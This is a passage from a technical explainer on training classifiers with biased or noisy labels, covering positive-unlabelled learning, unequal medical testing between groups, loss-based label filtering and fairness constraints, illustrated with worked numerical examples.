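Most methods assume that the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives, an assumption called "selected completely at random". Under this assumption, if a share c of the positives have labels, the true rate at any x is the recorded rate divided by c. With an error-free test, 960 of the 1,800 ill people in the running example have a positive label, so c is 0.53. Dividing the recorded rates of 2% and 40% by 0.53 gives 3.8% and 75%. Both figures are wrong because doctors did not test ill people at random.

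Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, let the chance of a label vary with the features, an assumption they call "selected at random". Their propensity is the chance that a true positive with features x has a label. It equals e(x) if the test is error-free and doctors choose whom to test by recorded features alone. If the chance also depends on how likely the case is to be positive, beyond what the features account for, the positives are "selected not at random".

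Ordinary inverse-probability weighting does not work here because there are no labelled negatives to weight. Bekker and colleagues reason that each labelled positive represents 1/e(x) positives, of which 1/e(x) − 1 are hidden among the unlabelled cases. They therefore give each labelled positive a weight of 1/e(x) as a positive and a weight of 1 − 1/e(x), which is below zero, as a negative. Each unlabelled case gets a weight of 1 as a negative.

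In the low-risk group, each labelled positive has weight 5 as a positive and weight −4 as a negative. The 160 labelled positives therefore count as 800 ill people and subtract 640 from the 7,840 unlabelled cases, which leaves 7,200 healthy people. Both totals are correct. The noise-corrected loss gives the same weights when α = 0 and β = 1 − e(x).

The method works only if α is zero, meaning that no healthy person has a positive label. With the real blood test, 144 of the 256 low-risk people with positive labels are healthy. An ill low-risk person has a 0.14 chance of having a positive label, so the method divides 256 by 0.14 and estimates 1,829 ill low-risk people, when the true number is 800.

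It also needs the right propensities, and underestimating one causes a larger error than overestimating it by the same factor. With an error-free test, halving the low-risk propensity to 0.10 doubles the estimated number of ill people from 800 to 1,600, while doubling it to 0.40 halves the estimate to 400.

### Estimating the propensities

The propensities cannot be estimated from the recorded labels alone. If 2% of a group have a positive label, 10% might be ill with a propensity of 20%, 40% might be ill with a propensity of 5%, or 2% might be ill with a propensity of 100%. Bekker and colleagues assume that the propensity depends on only some of the features. It is then constant among people with the same values of those features, so a method for positives selected completely at random can estimate it. Such a method needs a further assumption, for example that some patients are certain to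 be ill. If 20% of those patients have a positive label, the propensity is 0.20. This is the maximum anchor again, and it fails in the same way when nobody is certain to be ill.

Splitting the data by every combination of features leaves few cases in each part, so Bekker and colleagues estimate everything together with an expectation-maximisation algorithm, a method that alternates between guessing hidden values and refitting the model to the guesses. Theirs is called SAR-EM. It starts from a classifier that treats unlabelled cases as negative. Given a current forecast f and propensity e, it estimates the chance that an unlabelled case is positive as

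f(1 − e) / (1 − fe)

With f = 0.10 and e = 0.20, the chance that an unlabelled low-risk person is ill comes to 8.2%, which is correct, since 640 of the 7,840 unlabelled low-risk people are ill. The algorithm then refits the classifier, counting each unlabelled case partly as a positive and partly as a negative. It also refits the propensity model, weighting each case by its chance of being positive, and then repeats the process.

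A weakness of filling in labels this way is that a classifier that predicts illness for everyone has zero expected loss, because the algorithm then labels every unlabelled case as positive. When ill and healthy people can have the same features, Bekker and colleagues advise using the algorithm only to estimate the propensities and then retraining the classifier with the weights.

SAR-EM was tested on eight data sets of text, images and tables. Added artificial features gave each positive case a chance of between 0.2 and 0.8 of keeping its label, and the algorithm was told which features these were. Across the data sets, SAR-EM ranked significantly better on AUC than two methods that assume selection completely at random, and better than treating unlabelled cases as negative. Treating them as negative sometimes beat those two methods. A developer who does not know which features determined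 which cases were tested would have less information than the algorithm had here.

### Missing tags

Websites that tag documents have the same problem on a larger scale. An editor who tags a Wikipedia article has probably judged the tag relevant, but nobody can check the hundreds of thousands of tags that the article does not have. Schultheis and Babbar (2021), in *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels*, treat a missing tag as a false negative and assume that there are no false positives. Each tag has its own propensity p, which is the same for every article. Researchers commonly estimate p with a model in which rarer tags have lower propensities.

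The corrected loss again counts a recorded tag 1/p times as a positive and 1 − 1/p times as a negative. Schultheis and Babbar prove that no other unbiased loss exists, so a developer cannot reduce the variance by switching to another one. The variance grows in proportion to 1/p when p is small. As with backward correction, the corrected log loss has no lower bound. With squared error, the forecast that minimizes the corrected loss for a recorded tag with p = 0.2 is 5, which is not a probability.

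In their experiments with a linear model, training on incomplete tags generally required stronger regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple. Some losses also divide by an article's number of true tags, which is unknown when tags are missing. The unbiased versions of these losses varied so much that the uncorrected originals worked better.

### Unequal testing between groups

Chang and colleagues use the term disparate censorship for data in which doctors test one group of patients more often than another and untested patients are recorded as negative. They distinguish it from undertesting, in which doctors test patients in one group less often than patients in the other with the same risk.

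Disparate censorship can occur without undertesting. If doctors test strictly by risk and one group is older and sicker, that group gets more tests, but equally ill people in both groups are tested at the same rate. Undertesting can also occur without disparate censorship, if doctors test a group's high-risk patients too rarely and its low-risk patients too often, so that its overall testing rate matches the other group's.

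The labels can affect later care. Suppose the 2,000 high-risk patients come in equal numbers from two neighbourhoods, half of the patients in each are ill, and doctors test 90% in one and 70% in the other. With an error-free test, the recorded rates are 45% and 35%. A model that can tell the neighbourhoods apart forecasts those rates. If doctors then set their testing rate at twice the forecast, they again test 90% and 70%. Each new round of data then shows the same gap, even though illness is equally common in both neighbourhoods.

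Unequal testing does not always make a model rank one group's patients less accurately than another's. Chang and colleagues analyse when it does, assuming that tests are error-free and that the features perfectly separate ill from healthy people. They compare the groups on two measures, the AUC within each group and how often its ill members rank above the other group's healthy members.

If both groups have the same mix of features and the same risk at each x, no gap arises even when doctors undertest one group, because the features don't distinguish the groups, though the forecasts may still be too low for everyone.

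If the groups have different features but the same risk at each x, the result depends on which group doctors undertest. Chang and colleagues assume that doctors test everyone above a risk threshold and a few people below it at random. They prove that the gap disappears with enough data if the lower-risk group has the higher threshold, or if no ill person goes untested. Under this assumption, doctors are least likely to miss the sickest people within a group, so the labels preserve the order of risk. In simulations with ten features, undertesting the higher-risk group steadily widened the gaps. Undertesting the lower-risk group left an AUC gap of at most 0.01, since that group had few ill people to miss.

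If the same features indicate different risks in the two groups, as when heart attacks cause different symptoms in women and men, the doctors' rule for testing also matters. The proof for this case assumes linear rules. No gap arises if, within each group, the doctors' rule weighs the features in the same proportions as the true boundary and differs only in its threshold. In the simulations, the gaps grew as the angle between one group's true boundary and the doctors' rule increased.

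### Evidence from emergency departments

Chang and colleagues found that Black patients at a Boston hospital received several common tests, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays, at lower rates than White patients. Differences in illness could explain this, so a later study, *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024), matched Black and White emergency patients at that hospital and one in Michigan by age, sex, main complaint and triage score, the urgency rating a nurse assigns on arrival.

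Before matching, White patients in Boston were 9.1 percentage points more likely than Black patients to have a blood count. After matching, the difference was 1.7 points. White patients also had slightly more metabolic panels and blood cultures, while Black patients were about 2 points more likely to have a troponin test, which helps detect heart damage. The Michigan results were similar.

The gap in blood-culture testing in Boston was only 0.9 percentage points, but that is large relative to the testing rates, which were 10.3% for White patients and 9.5% for Black patients. If both groups were equally ill and untested patients counted as negative, Black patients would have about 8% fewer recorded infections. The study cannot establish that they were equally ill. The matching also relies on triage scores, which may be biased, though the results were similar without them.

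### An algorithm that uses the testing record

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, designed an algorithm for data that show both the labels and who had a test. They call it Disparate Censorship Expectation-Maximization, or DCEM. It assumes that tests are error-free and that doctors choose whom to test by recorded features and group. It has five steps:

1. Train a classifier f on the tested patients only.
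2. Train a second model to predict, from a patient's features and group, whether the patient had a test. Its forecast t̂ is an estimate of the labelling probability and stays fixed from then on.
3. Give each patient a working label Q, which is the test result if there is one and f's current forecast if not.
4. Retrain f to minimise the sum over all patients of ℓ(Q, f) + Q × ℓ(Ỹ, f × t̂), where ℓ is the log loss.
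5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the forecasts stop changing.

The first term in step 4 keeps the forecast close to the working label. The second term compares the recorded label with f × t̂, the chance that a patient is both ill and tested. Only such patients can be recorded as positive.

For an untested patient the recorded label is 0, so the second term is −Q ln(1 − f × t̂). This term lowers the forecast, most strongly for patients whom doctors usually test. For an untested high-risk patient with a working label of 0.50 and a t̂ of 0.80, the loss is lowest at a forecast of 37%. For an untested low-risk patient with a working label of 0.10 and a t̂ of 0.20, it is lowest at 9.8%. Chang and Wiens argue that this counteracts the bias, because forecasts fall less in a group that doctors test too rarely than in one they test often.

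For a tested patient, the second term counts a positive result twice and a negative result once, so the forecasts are not accurate probabilities. In the running example with an error-free test, a model flexible enough to treat the two risk groups separately would forecast about 16% and 63% instead of 10% and 50%. Chang and Wiens aim for correct rankings, which doubling the weight of the positives does not affect.

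The algorithm removes most but not all of the distortion in the recorded labels. Suppose there are two kinds of patient, 30% of each kind are ill, and doctors test 20% of one kind and 80% of the other. The recorded rates are 6% and 24%. The algorithm's forecasts would settle at about 40% and 44%, while a flexible model trained only on the tested patients would learn 30% for both.

### How the algorithm differs from weighting

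Inverse-probability weighting is unstable when labelling probabilities are close to zero. Chang and Wiens expect such probabilities to be common, because doctors often follow sharp rules, such as testing only patients with a certain symptom. Their algorithm uses all patients and multiplies the forecast by t̂ instead of dividing the loss by it, so a small t̂ cannot produce a huge weight. If t̂ is zero, the second term has no effect and the forecast stays at its imputed value. The algorithm remains stable, but it has learned nothing about those patients and extrapolates from others.

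SAR-EM also uses everyone, but without information on who was tested. It treats a healthy patient with a negative result the same way as an untested one, so it doesn't use the fact that the tested patient is certainly negative. Its estimate for an unlabelled low-risk patient is therefore 8.2%, an average over tested and untested people, while DCEM uses 10% for the untested.

### Results in simulation

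Chang and Wiens generated patients from two groups, using 20,000 of them for training, and repeated the experiment with many different boundaries between ill and healthy. In the main setting, doctors tested a quarter of the patients. One group was half as likely to be ill as the other but twice as likely to be tested. The table gives the AUC on the true labels.

| | Median AUC | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|
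| Trained on recorded labels | 0.657 | |
| Trained on tested patients only | 0.815 | 0.623 |
| DCEM | 0.787 | 0.768 |

Training on the tested patients alone worked better than DCEM in the typical case, as theory suggests when recorded features and group explain who was tested. But it failed badly for some boundaries, probably because the model had to extrapolate to kinds of patient whom doctors seldom tested. DCEM was worse by 0.028 in the median and better by 0.145 in the worst case.

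DCEM also reduced the difference between groups, which Chang and Wiens measured as the area between the two groups' ROC curves. An ROC curve shows what share of ill people a model finds at each rate of false alarms. The median gap was 0.030 for DCEM and 0.034 for the next best method, which had a much lower AUC of 0.677. Among models with an AUC between 0.825 and 0.875, the average gap was 0.028 for DCEM and 0.050 for training on tested patients only.

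The simulation followed the causal model that DCEM assumes, so the conditions favoured it. When doctors tested the less ill group less often, DCEM no longer beat the competing methods on group gaps. At high testing rates, training on tested patients alone was enough. At low testing rates, no method reduced the gap much, and Chang acknowledges in *Measuring and Mitigating the Impact of Biases in Laboratory Testing* that the approach eventually fails when too few patients have tests. In the lending simulation of Valdrighi and colleagues, DCEM ended further from the model trained on every label than their worst-case method did.

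### Results on sepsis

Chang and Wiens also used records of 5,301 intensive-care patients to predict who would develop sepsis within eight hours of a three-hour observation period. About 90% of these patients had a blood culture, so the researchers treated the recorded outcomes as true. They then simulated doctors who chose whom to test by a weighted score of warning signs, and relabelled the patients without a simulated test as negative.

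DCEM had a median AUC of 0.620, the highest of any method trained on the altered labels. DragonNet, a neural network for estimating causal effects, came next with 0.593. DCEM was close to the best possible result, the 0.633 reached by a network trained on the original outcomes, but even that is poor, since an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The test set had only about 1,060 patients.

Three other methods had smaller median gaps between Black and White patients than DCEM, whose gap was 0.105. The gap was 0.088 for DragonNet, 0.082 for a model trained on one racial group only, and 0.070 for group peer loss, a noise correction that assumes errors are uniform within each group. The model trained on one group had an AUC of 0.342, so it ranked patients worse than chance and its small gap means little. The AUC of group peer loss varied by 0.182 across the simulated testing rules, compared with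 0.065 for DCEM. DragonNet is harder to dismiss, because its AUC was only 0.027 lower than DCEM's and varied less, but it did much worse than DCEM in the simulation.

### Undiagnosed disease in real records

More recent studies apply positive-unlabelled learning to diagnoses that doctors actually missed. In *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease*, Tran, Fu and colleagues (2025) used the records of 97,403 patients in the University of California, Los Angeles health system, of whom 4,250 had an Alzheimer's diagnosis. For each population, the table shows the share of patients with a diagnosis and estimates of how common the disease is. The last row divides the diagnosed share by the estimated prevalence, which gives the propensity if the estimates hold for these patients and no diagnosis is false.

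| | White | African American | Hispanic | East Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed | 4.3% | 5.8% | 4.3% | 3.9% |
| Estimated true rate | 10% | 18.6% | 14% | 7.4% |
| Implied propensity | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.53 |

The implied false-negative rate ranges from 47% to 69%, and a model trained on the diagnoses would learn almost no difference between the White and Hispanic patients.

Tran and colleagues first trained a model to separate diagnosed patients from the rest and treated anyone who scored below every diagnosed patient as a reliable negative. They then labelled the highest-scoring undiagnosed patients in each group as positive until the group's share of positives matched the estimated true rate. Finally, they trained a classifier on all these labels and chose a separate cut-off for each group.

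Their method found 77% to 81% of the positives in each group, compared with 39% to 53% for models that treated undiagnosed patients as negative. The separate cut-offs account for part of this difference, but the new method also ranked patients better, with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.95. Its positive predictions were somewhat less reliable, and for White patients 80% were correct, compared with 86% for the better of the two ordinary models.

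These figures depend on a proxy for the true diagnosis, because nobody examined the undiagnosed patients. Tran and colleagues counted a patient as positive if the records contained related diagnoses or medicines. By this measure about 19% of East Asian patients had the disease, while the population estimate is 7.4%, so the proxy probably includes many people without Alzheimer's. They also compared genetic risk scores, which do not depend on doctors' records. Patients classified as positive by the model had higher scores than those classified as negative in the White, Hispanic and East Asian groups, but they did not report the same result for African American patients.

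*Detecting Opioid Use Disorder in Health Claims Data With Positive Unlabeled Learning* also notes that patients with severe symptoms are more likely to have a diagnosis, and that stigma keeps some people from disclosing their drug use. *Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans' Electronic Health Records* therefore uses a method for positives that are not selected at random, which sorts the recorded positives into clusters instead of treating them as one random sample.

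### Leaving the untested patients unlabelled

A developer can also keep the untested patients in the data without giving them a label. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, do this to estimate how well a finished model will work at a hospital that has no outcome data yet. The new hospital's patients differ from those at the first hospital, which supplied the data and has outcomes only for tested patients. The method therefore multiplies each tested patient's loss by one over the labelling probability and by the ratio of how common such patients are at the new hospital to how common they are at the first. The estimator is doubly robust in form.

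They tried their estimator on intensive-care records from several American hospitals, simulating the outcomes and which patients were tested so that they knew the true error. It had the least bias across the three hospitals whose patients differed from the original ones. A method that corrected only for the difference between hospitals overstated the model's error, and the overstatement grew as testing depended more strongly on the patients' features. Every method became biased when an unrecorded factor influenced both testing and illness.

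They then used real laboratory results, which exist only where a clinician ordered the test. For a marker of heart failure, the error measured on the original hospital's tested patients was much lower than the error they estimated for two of the new hospitals. Neither figure can be confirmed from the records.

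## How discarding suspect labels creates a new selection bias

A corrected loss keeps every recorded label and changes how much it counts. Developers of large neural networks more often try to guess which labels are wrong, then drop them or replace them with the network's own predictions. This avoids estimating a matrix of noise rates, but the filter now determines which cases keep their recorded labels. Because the filtering depends on those labels, it changes the noise rates among the cases that remain, as balancing the classes did for the blood test.

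### The small-loss rule

Most filters use the small-loss rule, which treats a label as correct if a partly trained network already fits it well. The usual steps are:

1. Train the network on all the recorded labels for a few rounds, often 10 to 40.
2. Compute each example's loss on its recorded label.
3. Keep the examples with the smallest losses. If the estimated noise rate is 20%, keep 80% of them.
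4. Train on the kept examples for another round and return to step 2.

Co-teaching, a widely used selection method, trains two networks that choose examples for each other, so neither learns directly from its own mistaken choices. Selection multiplies each example's loss by 1 or 0, so *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes it as a special case of reweighting.

The rule relies on networks learning correct labels first. Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, attribute this to the way training adds up the adjustments from individual examples. Correctly labelled pictures of dogs resemble one another, so their adjustments reinforce each other. Randomly wrong labels produce scattered adjustments that have little combined effect. Once the network fits the correct labels, their adjustments shrink, those from the wrong labels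 dominate, and the network memorises the wrong labels. The explanation assumes that the correct label is the most common one for each kind of picture. It is weaker when errors follow a pattern. If many trucks are labelled "automobile", their adjustments also reinforce one another, and the network learns the wrong label early.

### What the rule keeps and drops

A large loss can mean that the label is wrong, or that the label is right and the network has not yet learned that kind of case. Suppose a developer has photographs of 850 dogs and 150 wolves, and 100 of the 1,000 labels are wrong. After a few rounds of training, the network tends to predict "dog" because it has seen far more dogs than wolves. The developer then keeps the 900 examples with the smallest losses.

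| Photographs | Number | Forecast for "wolf" | Loss | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs labelled dog | 800 | 10% | 0.11 | 800 |
| Wolves labelled dog | 50 | 25% | 0.29 | 50 |
| Wolves labelled wolf, typical pictures | 50 | 40% | 0.92 | 50 |
| Wolves labelled wolf, unusual pictures | 50 | 20% | 1.61 | 0 |
| Dogs labelled wolf | 50 | 10% | 2.30 | 0 |

The filter lowers the share of wrong labels from 10% to 5.6%, but it also drops every unusual picture of a wolf and keeps every wolf labelled "dog". As a result, the share of wolves with the wrong label rises from a third to a half. The network trains on these labels in the next round, which makes it even less likely to recognise a wolf.

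Both mistakes harm the trained model. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2023), in *Late Stopping*, consider correctly labelled hard examples critical for approaching the best possible accuracy. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, found that the most harmful wrong labels are those the network predicts early in training, like the wolves labelled "dog". In the network's internal representation, these examples lie near the centre of the wrong class. The 2025 paper proposes checking the kept examples again with a network from later in training, since losing some correct examples does less damage than keeping these wrong ones.

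People make many errors of this plausible kind. In CIFAR-100N, a version of the CIFAR-100 image set labeled by people, 35% of the wrong labels name a class closely related to the true one. The audit in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) caught 28% of these errors and 54% of the others. Removing everything it caught would raise the share of wrong labels that are plausible from 35% to about 46%.

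### When the features do not settle the label

A clear photograph usually has one right label, but two patients with the same records can have different outcomes. Suppose the health service trains a network on its 3,200 test results, and the network learns the recorded positive rates of 16% for the low-risk group and 40% for the high-risk group. A negative result then has a loss of 0.17 in the low-risk group and 0.51 in the high-risk group. A positive result has a loss of 0.92 in the high-risk group and 1.83 in the low-risk group.

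The test gave 512 wrong results, so the developer drops the 512 results with the largest losses. These include all 256 positives in the low-risk group and 256 of the 640 positives in the high-risk group. About 336 of the dropped results were correct. In the remaining data, nobody in the low-risk group has a positive result, and the positive rate in the high-risk group is 29%, although 50% of that group is actually ill. The share of wrong results has fallen only from 16% to 12.5%.

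Counting the dropped labels would not reveal the problem, because the filter drops exactly as many labels as there are errors. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels* states that the share of labels a filter flags equals the true share of wrong labels multiplied by recall and divided by precision. Recall is the share of wrong labels that the filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong. Here both are 34%, so they cancel.

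### Measurements on image data

Wei, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Bias in Sample Selection*, measured the effect on CIFAR-100, where every class has the same number of training images. They applied a small-loss filter and a filter that drops examples whose predictions keep changing. Both kept many more examples of some classes than of others, because some classes are harder for a network to learn. In a test with 60% symmetric noise, the imbalance under the small-loss filter grew during training. Both filters became better at separating correct from wrong labels in the overrepresented classes and worse in the underrepresented ones.

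The problem is greater when some classes are already rare. Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Imbalanced Noisy Data by Preventing Bias in Sample Selection*, mislabelled 40% of the images in a version of CIFAR-100 whose largest class had 20 times as many images as its smallest. Some correctly labelled images from rare classes had larger losses than wrongly labelled images from common ones, so no single loss cut-off could separate correct labels from wrong ones.

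The table gives test accuracy in per cent under heavy noise and imbalance. The first two result columns come from Wei and colleagues and the last two from Liu and colleagues. "New method" means the remedy each group proposes.

| | CIFAR-10, 100:1, 50% noise | CIFAR-100, 100:1, 50% noise | CIFAR-10, 50:1, 60% noise | CIFAR-100, 50:1, 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 38.7 | 14.2 | 24.0 | 9.4 |
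| Co-teaching | 22.9 | 13.5 | 21.3 | 11.2 |
| Best other method | 65.1 | 30.3 | 35.6 | 18.6 |
| New method | 67.3 | 34.8 | 54.1 | 27.3 |

Co-teaching did worse than training on all the noisy labels in three of the four settings.

### Quotas and resampling

Liu and colleagues set the same quota for every class. The quota is the number of examples times one minus the noise rate, divided by the number of classes. From each recorded class, they keep that many examples with the smallest losses, or all of them if the class has fewer. For the dogs and wolves, the quota is 450, so the filter keeps 450 examples labelled "dog", all of them correctly, and all 150 labelled "wolf". Every wolf it keeps has the right label, but a third of the examples labelled "wolf" are dogs.

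Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the quota lets in wrong labels for rare classes. To limit the damage, they blend each kept image with another and give more weight to the one with the more confident prediction. They also relabel the dropped images using the network's past predictions, and leave out those whose new labels look unreliable. These additions account for much of the gain. On CIFAR-100 with 20% noise and an imbalance of 10:1, accuracy was 34.7% without a filter, 42.5% with the quota alone and 56.4% with the full method. Co-teaching reached 43.4%, slightly more than the quota alone, but with 60% noise the quota alone did better, at 22.5% against 18.1%.

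Wei and colleagues keep the filter's selections but draw more training examples from the classes it selected too rarely. They blend these with examples drawn mostly from the classes it selected more often, so that the network still sees enough variety. They also add several extra output layers to the network and keep an example only if all the layers used for selection agree.

With the same loss threshold as Co-teaching, their method raised average accuracy over Co-teaching's from 84.6% to 92.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 53.5% to 72.0% on CIFAR-100, under symmetric and instance-dependent noise of 20% and 40%. Part of this gain probably reflects a weak baseline. On CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise, they report 59.3% for Co-teaching, while Pan and colleagues got 70.5% with a different network and training procedure. The ablation is better evidence for the resampling. Removing the resampling lowered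 accuracy by 1.5 to 4.0 points in four settings.

### Looking at trends instead of loss

Pan and colleagues designed confidence tracking to recover hard examples with correct labels. After each round, the method measures the gap between the network's confidence in the recorded label and its confidence in each other class. It keeps an example, however large its loss, if all these gaps tend to grow according to the Mann–Kendall test, which compares every pair of rounds and counts how often the later value is higher. After 30 rounds, at the 1% significance level that Pan and colleagues chose, the later value must be higher in about 65% of pairs.

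Confidence tracking adds its choices to those of an existing filter. With a common small-loss filter on CIFAR-100, it raised the share of correct labels kept from 69% to 82%, averaged over four kinds of noise, with little loss of precision. Accuracy rose most where the errors followed a pattern. It rose from 65.3% to 68.8% when 40% of the labels were changed to a related class, and from 64.0% to 65.2% with 50% symmetric noise. On large sets of web images, the gains were mostly below one percentage point. These tests did not include data in which some classes were deliberately made rare, where confidence in a correct label may rise too slowly for the method to keep it.

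*Debiased Sample Selection for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Pan, Wei and Xie, 2026) combines two further changes. The first, marginal distribution adjustment, divides the network's predicted probability for each class by its average prediction for that class, then rescales the results to sum to 100%. It keeps an example if the most likely class then matches the recorded label. In the example above, the average predicted probability of "wolf" is about 13%. For the unusual wolves, the adjustment raises the probability of "wolf" from 20% to 63%, so their labels are kept. For the wolves labelled "dog", it raises the probability from 25% to 70%, so their labels are discarded. For ordinary dogs, the probability rises only to 43%, so they are still classified as dogs.

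The adjustment finds every error here because the network gives every wolf picture a higher wolf probability than it gives the dog pictures. The adjustment also treats all classes as equally common. If the predicted probabilities were accurate, most pictures with a 20% chance of showing a wolf would show dogs, and the adjustment would mislabel those dogs as wolves.

The second change, candidate class selection, deals with wrong labels that get through the filter. It uses the Mann–Kendall test to find classes in which the network's confidence is rising, and temporarily removes them from the competing classes in the loss. If a wolf labelled "dog" stays in the data and the network's confidence in "wolf" is rising, training stops pushing that confidence down, so the network may learn the correct class.

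In one test on CIFAR-10 with 50% instance-dependent noise, 48% of the images in one class carried the label of another. The ordinary filter kept just over 500 correctly labelled images from the first class, and the adjusted filter kept more than 2,000. The gains in accuracy were smaller. On CIFAR-100N, the existing filter DIST reached 61.0% accuracy alone, 62.2% with confidence tracking, 63.7% with the two changes of 2026, and 64.3% with all three. On a version of CIFAR-10 with human labelling errors and a 10:1 imbalance, the two changes raised accuracy from 76.4% to 79.3%. Using class proportions from a small clean sample, instead of assuming equal classes, raised it to 79.9%.

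### Minority groups

Class quotas and adjusted forecasts protect rare classes, but a common class can also contain a rare group. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) uses a training signal to find such groups in Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which most land birds appear on land and most water birds on water. The signal flagged about 70% of the birds on the unusual background and 3.5% to 7.3% of the others. The method uses these flags to train the network on more of the rare cases.

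A developer who took the same flags as signs of wrong labels would instead drop the 462 flagged pictures. That would remove under 10% of the 4,795 examples but 169 of the 240 birds on the unusual background, cutting their share of the data from 5.0% to 1.6%.

*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) warns that filtering might remove a minority class or group entirely. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024), a survey and benchmark, found that filters work better on data sets where the underlying model classifies better. If this also holds within a data set, a filter is least reliable for the groups the model classifies worst. Fairness interventions that reweight groups after filtering can only act on the examples that remain.

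Relabelling suspect examples instead of dropping them doesn't avoid the problem. *Ordinal Adaptive Correction* (2025) corrected labels on Adience, a set of face photographs sorted by age group, after 40% of the labels had been made wrong. Without an adjustment for the network's bias toward common classes, the correction moved so many faces into the middle age groups that the youngest and oldest groups were left nearly empty.

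*Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) proposes a filter that occasionally selects suspect examples, those with large losses, if it has rarely used them before. If the loss then falls, the example probably belongs to a neglected group, and if it hardly falls, the label is probably wrong. In the comparison by Pan and colleagues, this method averaged 75.8% accuracy and Co-teaching averaged 76.0%, but the classes were balanced, so the method had little opportunity to help.

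### Whether weights can undo the filter

The health service's filter kept 384 of the 640 high-risk positives, or 60%, so under inverse-probability weighting each one it kept would count 1.67 times. That restores the group's recorded rate of 40%, including the test's errors, so the weights remove the filter's benefit along with its bias. They cannot restore the low-risk positives, because the filter kept none of them, which violates the overlap assumption. If it had kept two or three, their weights would be too large to be reliable.

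Even a filter that dropped exactly the 512 wrong results would leave a bias, because it would remove 30% of ill people but only 10% of healthy ones. The rate of illness among those left would be 8% in the low-risk group and 44% in the high-risk group, instead of 10% and 50%. Weighting the remaining positives by 1/0.7 and the remaining negatives by 1/0.9 would give the right rates. But those weights require α and β, and a developer who knows them can use the noise-corrected loss on all 3,200 results without finding the errors.

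Reducing the weights of suspect examples does less damage than discarding them, as long as the weights never reach zero. *Regularly Truncated M-estimators for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) argues that a filter should not simply discard examples with large losses, and that the examples it keeps should not all count equally, because some of their labels are wrong. Nonzero weights preserve some information about rare cases, though these cases still count for less than they should.

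Relabelling suspect examples can separate rare cases from mislabelled ones. Some methods send these examples to human experts, while *Learning on Imbalanced Noisy Data via Debiased Sample Selection and LLM-Driven Annotation* (Yuan, Chen and Zhang) uses a language model for data with rare classes. A developer can check a filter by relabelling a random sample of what it dropped from each group. If the health service accurately retested a random 50 of the 512 patients its filter dropped, it would find that about 33 of the original results were correct.

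## Fairness constraints and group weights as a repair

A developer who knows neither the error rates nor the labelling probabilities may still believe, for example, that an illness is equally common in two districts. If one district's records are reliable, the developer can use its rate as the true rate for the other, as with a base-rate anchor. Algorithmic fairness researchers have turned such beliefs about groups into training constraints and weights on the training cases.

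Most of the work uses three fairness standards. Demographic parity requires a model to make positive predictions at the same rate in every group. Equal opportunity requires it to identify the same share of the truly positive people in every group. Equalised odds also requires it to wrongly flag the same share of the truly negative people in every group. Developers usually have to check the last two against recorded labels.

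A fairness constraint rules out some classifiers, so it normally lowers accuracy. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, asked whether it could instead raise accuracy on the true labels when one group's records are biased.

### One group with bad records

Suppose a health service has 3,000 patients in a town and 1,000 in nearby villages. In both places, half the patients have a symptom. Illness affects 80% of patients with the symptom and 20% of those without it, so the best classifier predicts illness for everyone with the symptom. The town's records are complete and correct. In the villages, half the ill patients never enter the records, and 40% of the ill patients who do are recorded as healthy.

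| Villages | With symptom | Without symptom |
|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 500 |
| Truly ill | 400 | 100 |
| People in the records | 300 | 450 |
| Recorded as ill | 120 | 30 |
| Recorded rate | 40% | 7% |

A classifier trained on these records without a constraint predicts that every villager is healthy. The joint loss does not help, because selection here depends on the true label.

Equal opportunity on the recorded labels requires a classifier to find the same share of the people recorded as ill in the town and in the villages. The best classifier satisfies this constraint because it finds 80% in each, 1,200 of the 1,500 ill people in the town and 120 of the 150 people recorded as ill in the villages. A classifier that calls every villager healthy finds none of the villagers recorded as ill, so under the constraint it must find nobody in the town either. It makes 60 fewer apparent mistakes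 than the best classifier in the villages but 900 more in the town, so constrained training chooses the best classifier.

The constraint works because the missing and mislabelled people are a random sample of the ill villagers. This leaves fewer recorded positives, but the same share of them have the symptom.

### When the constraint recovers the best classifier

In the general model of Blum and Stangl, a disadvantaged group makes up a share d of the population. The best classifier flags the same share of each group and is wrong for the same share u of cases in each, with its mistakes falling at random. In the disadvantaged group, true positives enter the data with probability e₁ and true negatives with probability e₀, and a share β of the recorded true positives carry the label 0. Nobody truly negative is recorded as positive. With unlimited data, the equal opportunity constraint recovers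 the best classifier if

(1 − d)(1 − 2u) + d[(1 − u)(1 − 2β)e₁ − u e₀] > 0

(1 − d)(1 − 2u) + d[(1 − u)e₀ − u(1 − 2β)e₁] > 0

The proof shows that only three of the classifiers that satisfy the constraint on the records can have the fewest apparent mistakes: the best one, the one that always predicts 0 and the one that always predicts 1. The first condition rules out always predicting 0, and the second rules out always predicting 1. In the villages example, d is 0.25 and u is 0.2, and the left sides of the conditions are 0.42 and 0.645. Multiplying 0.42 by the 2,000 people with the symptom gives 840, the difference between the 900 and the 60.

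The conditions hold for any amount of under-representation and any β below 1 if the group is at most a quarter of the population and u is below one third, or if the group is at most a third and u is below one quarter. They can fail when the group is large and the outcome is hard to predict. If the villages held half of the patients and the best classifier were wrong for 40% of them, the left side of the first condition would be −0.07. The constrained classifier would then predict that everyone is healthy, so the bad records from the villages would also make the predictions for the town worse.

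### Other constraints and simple weights

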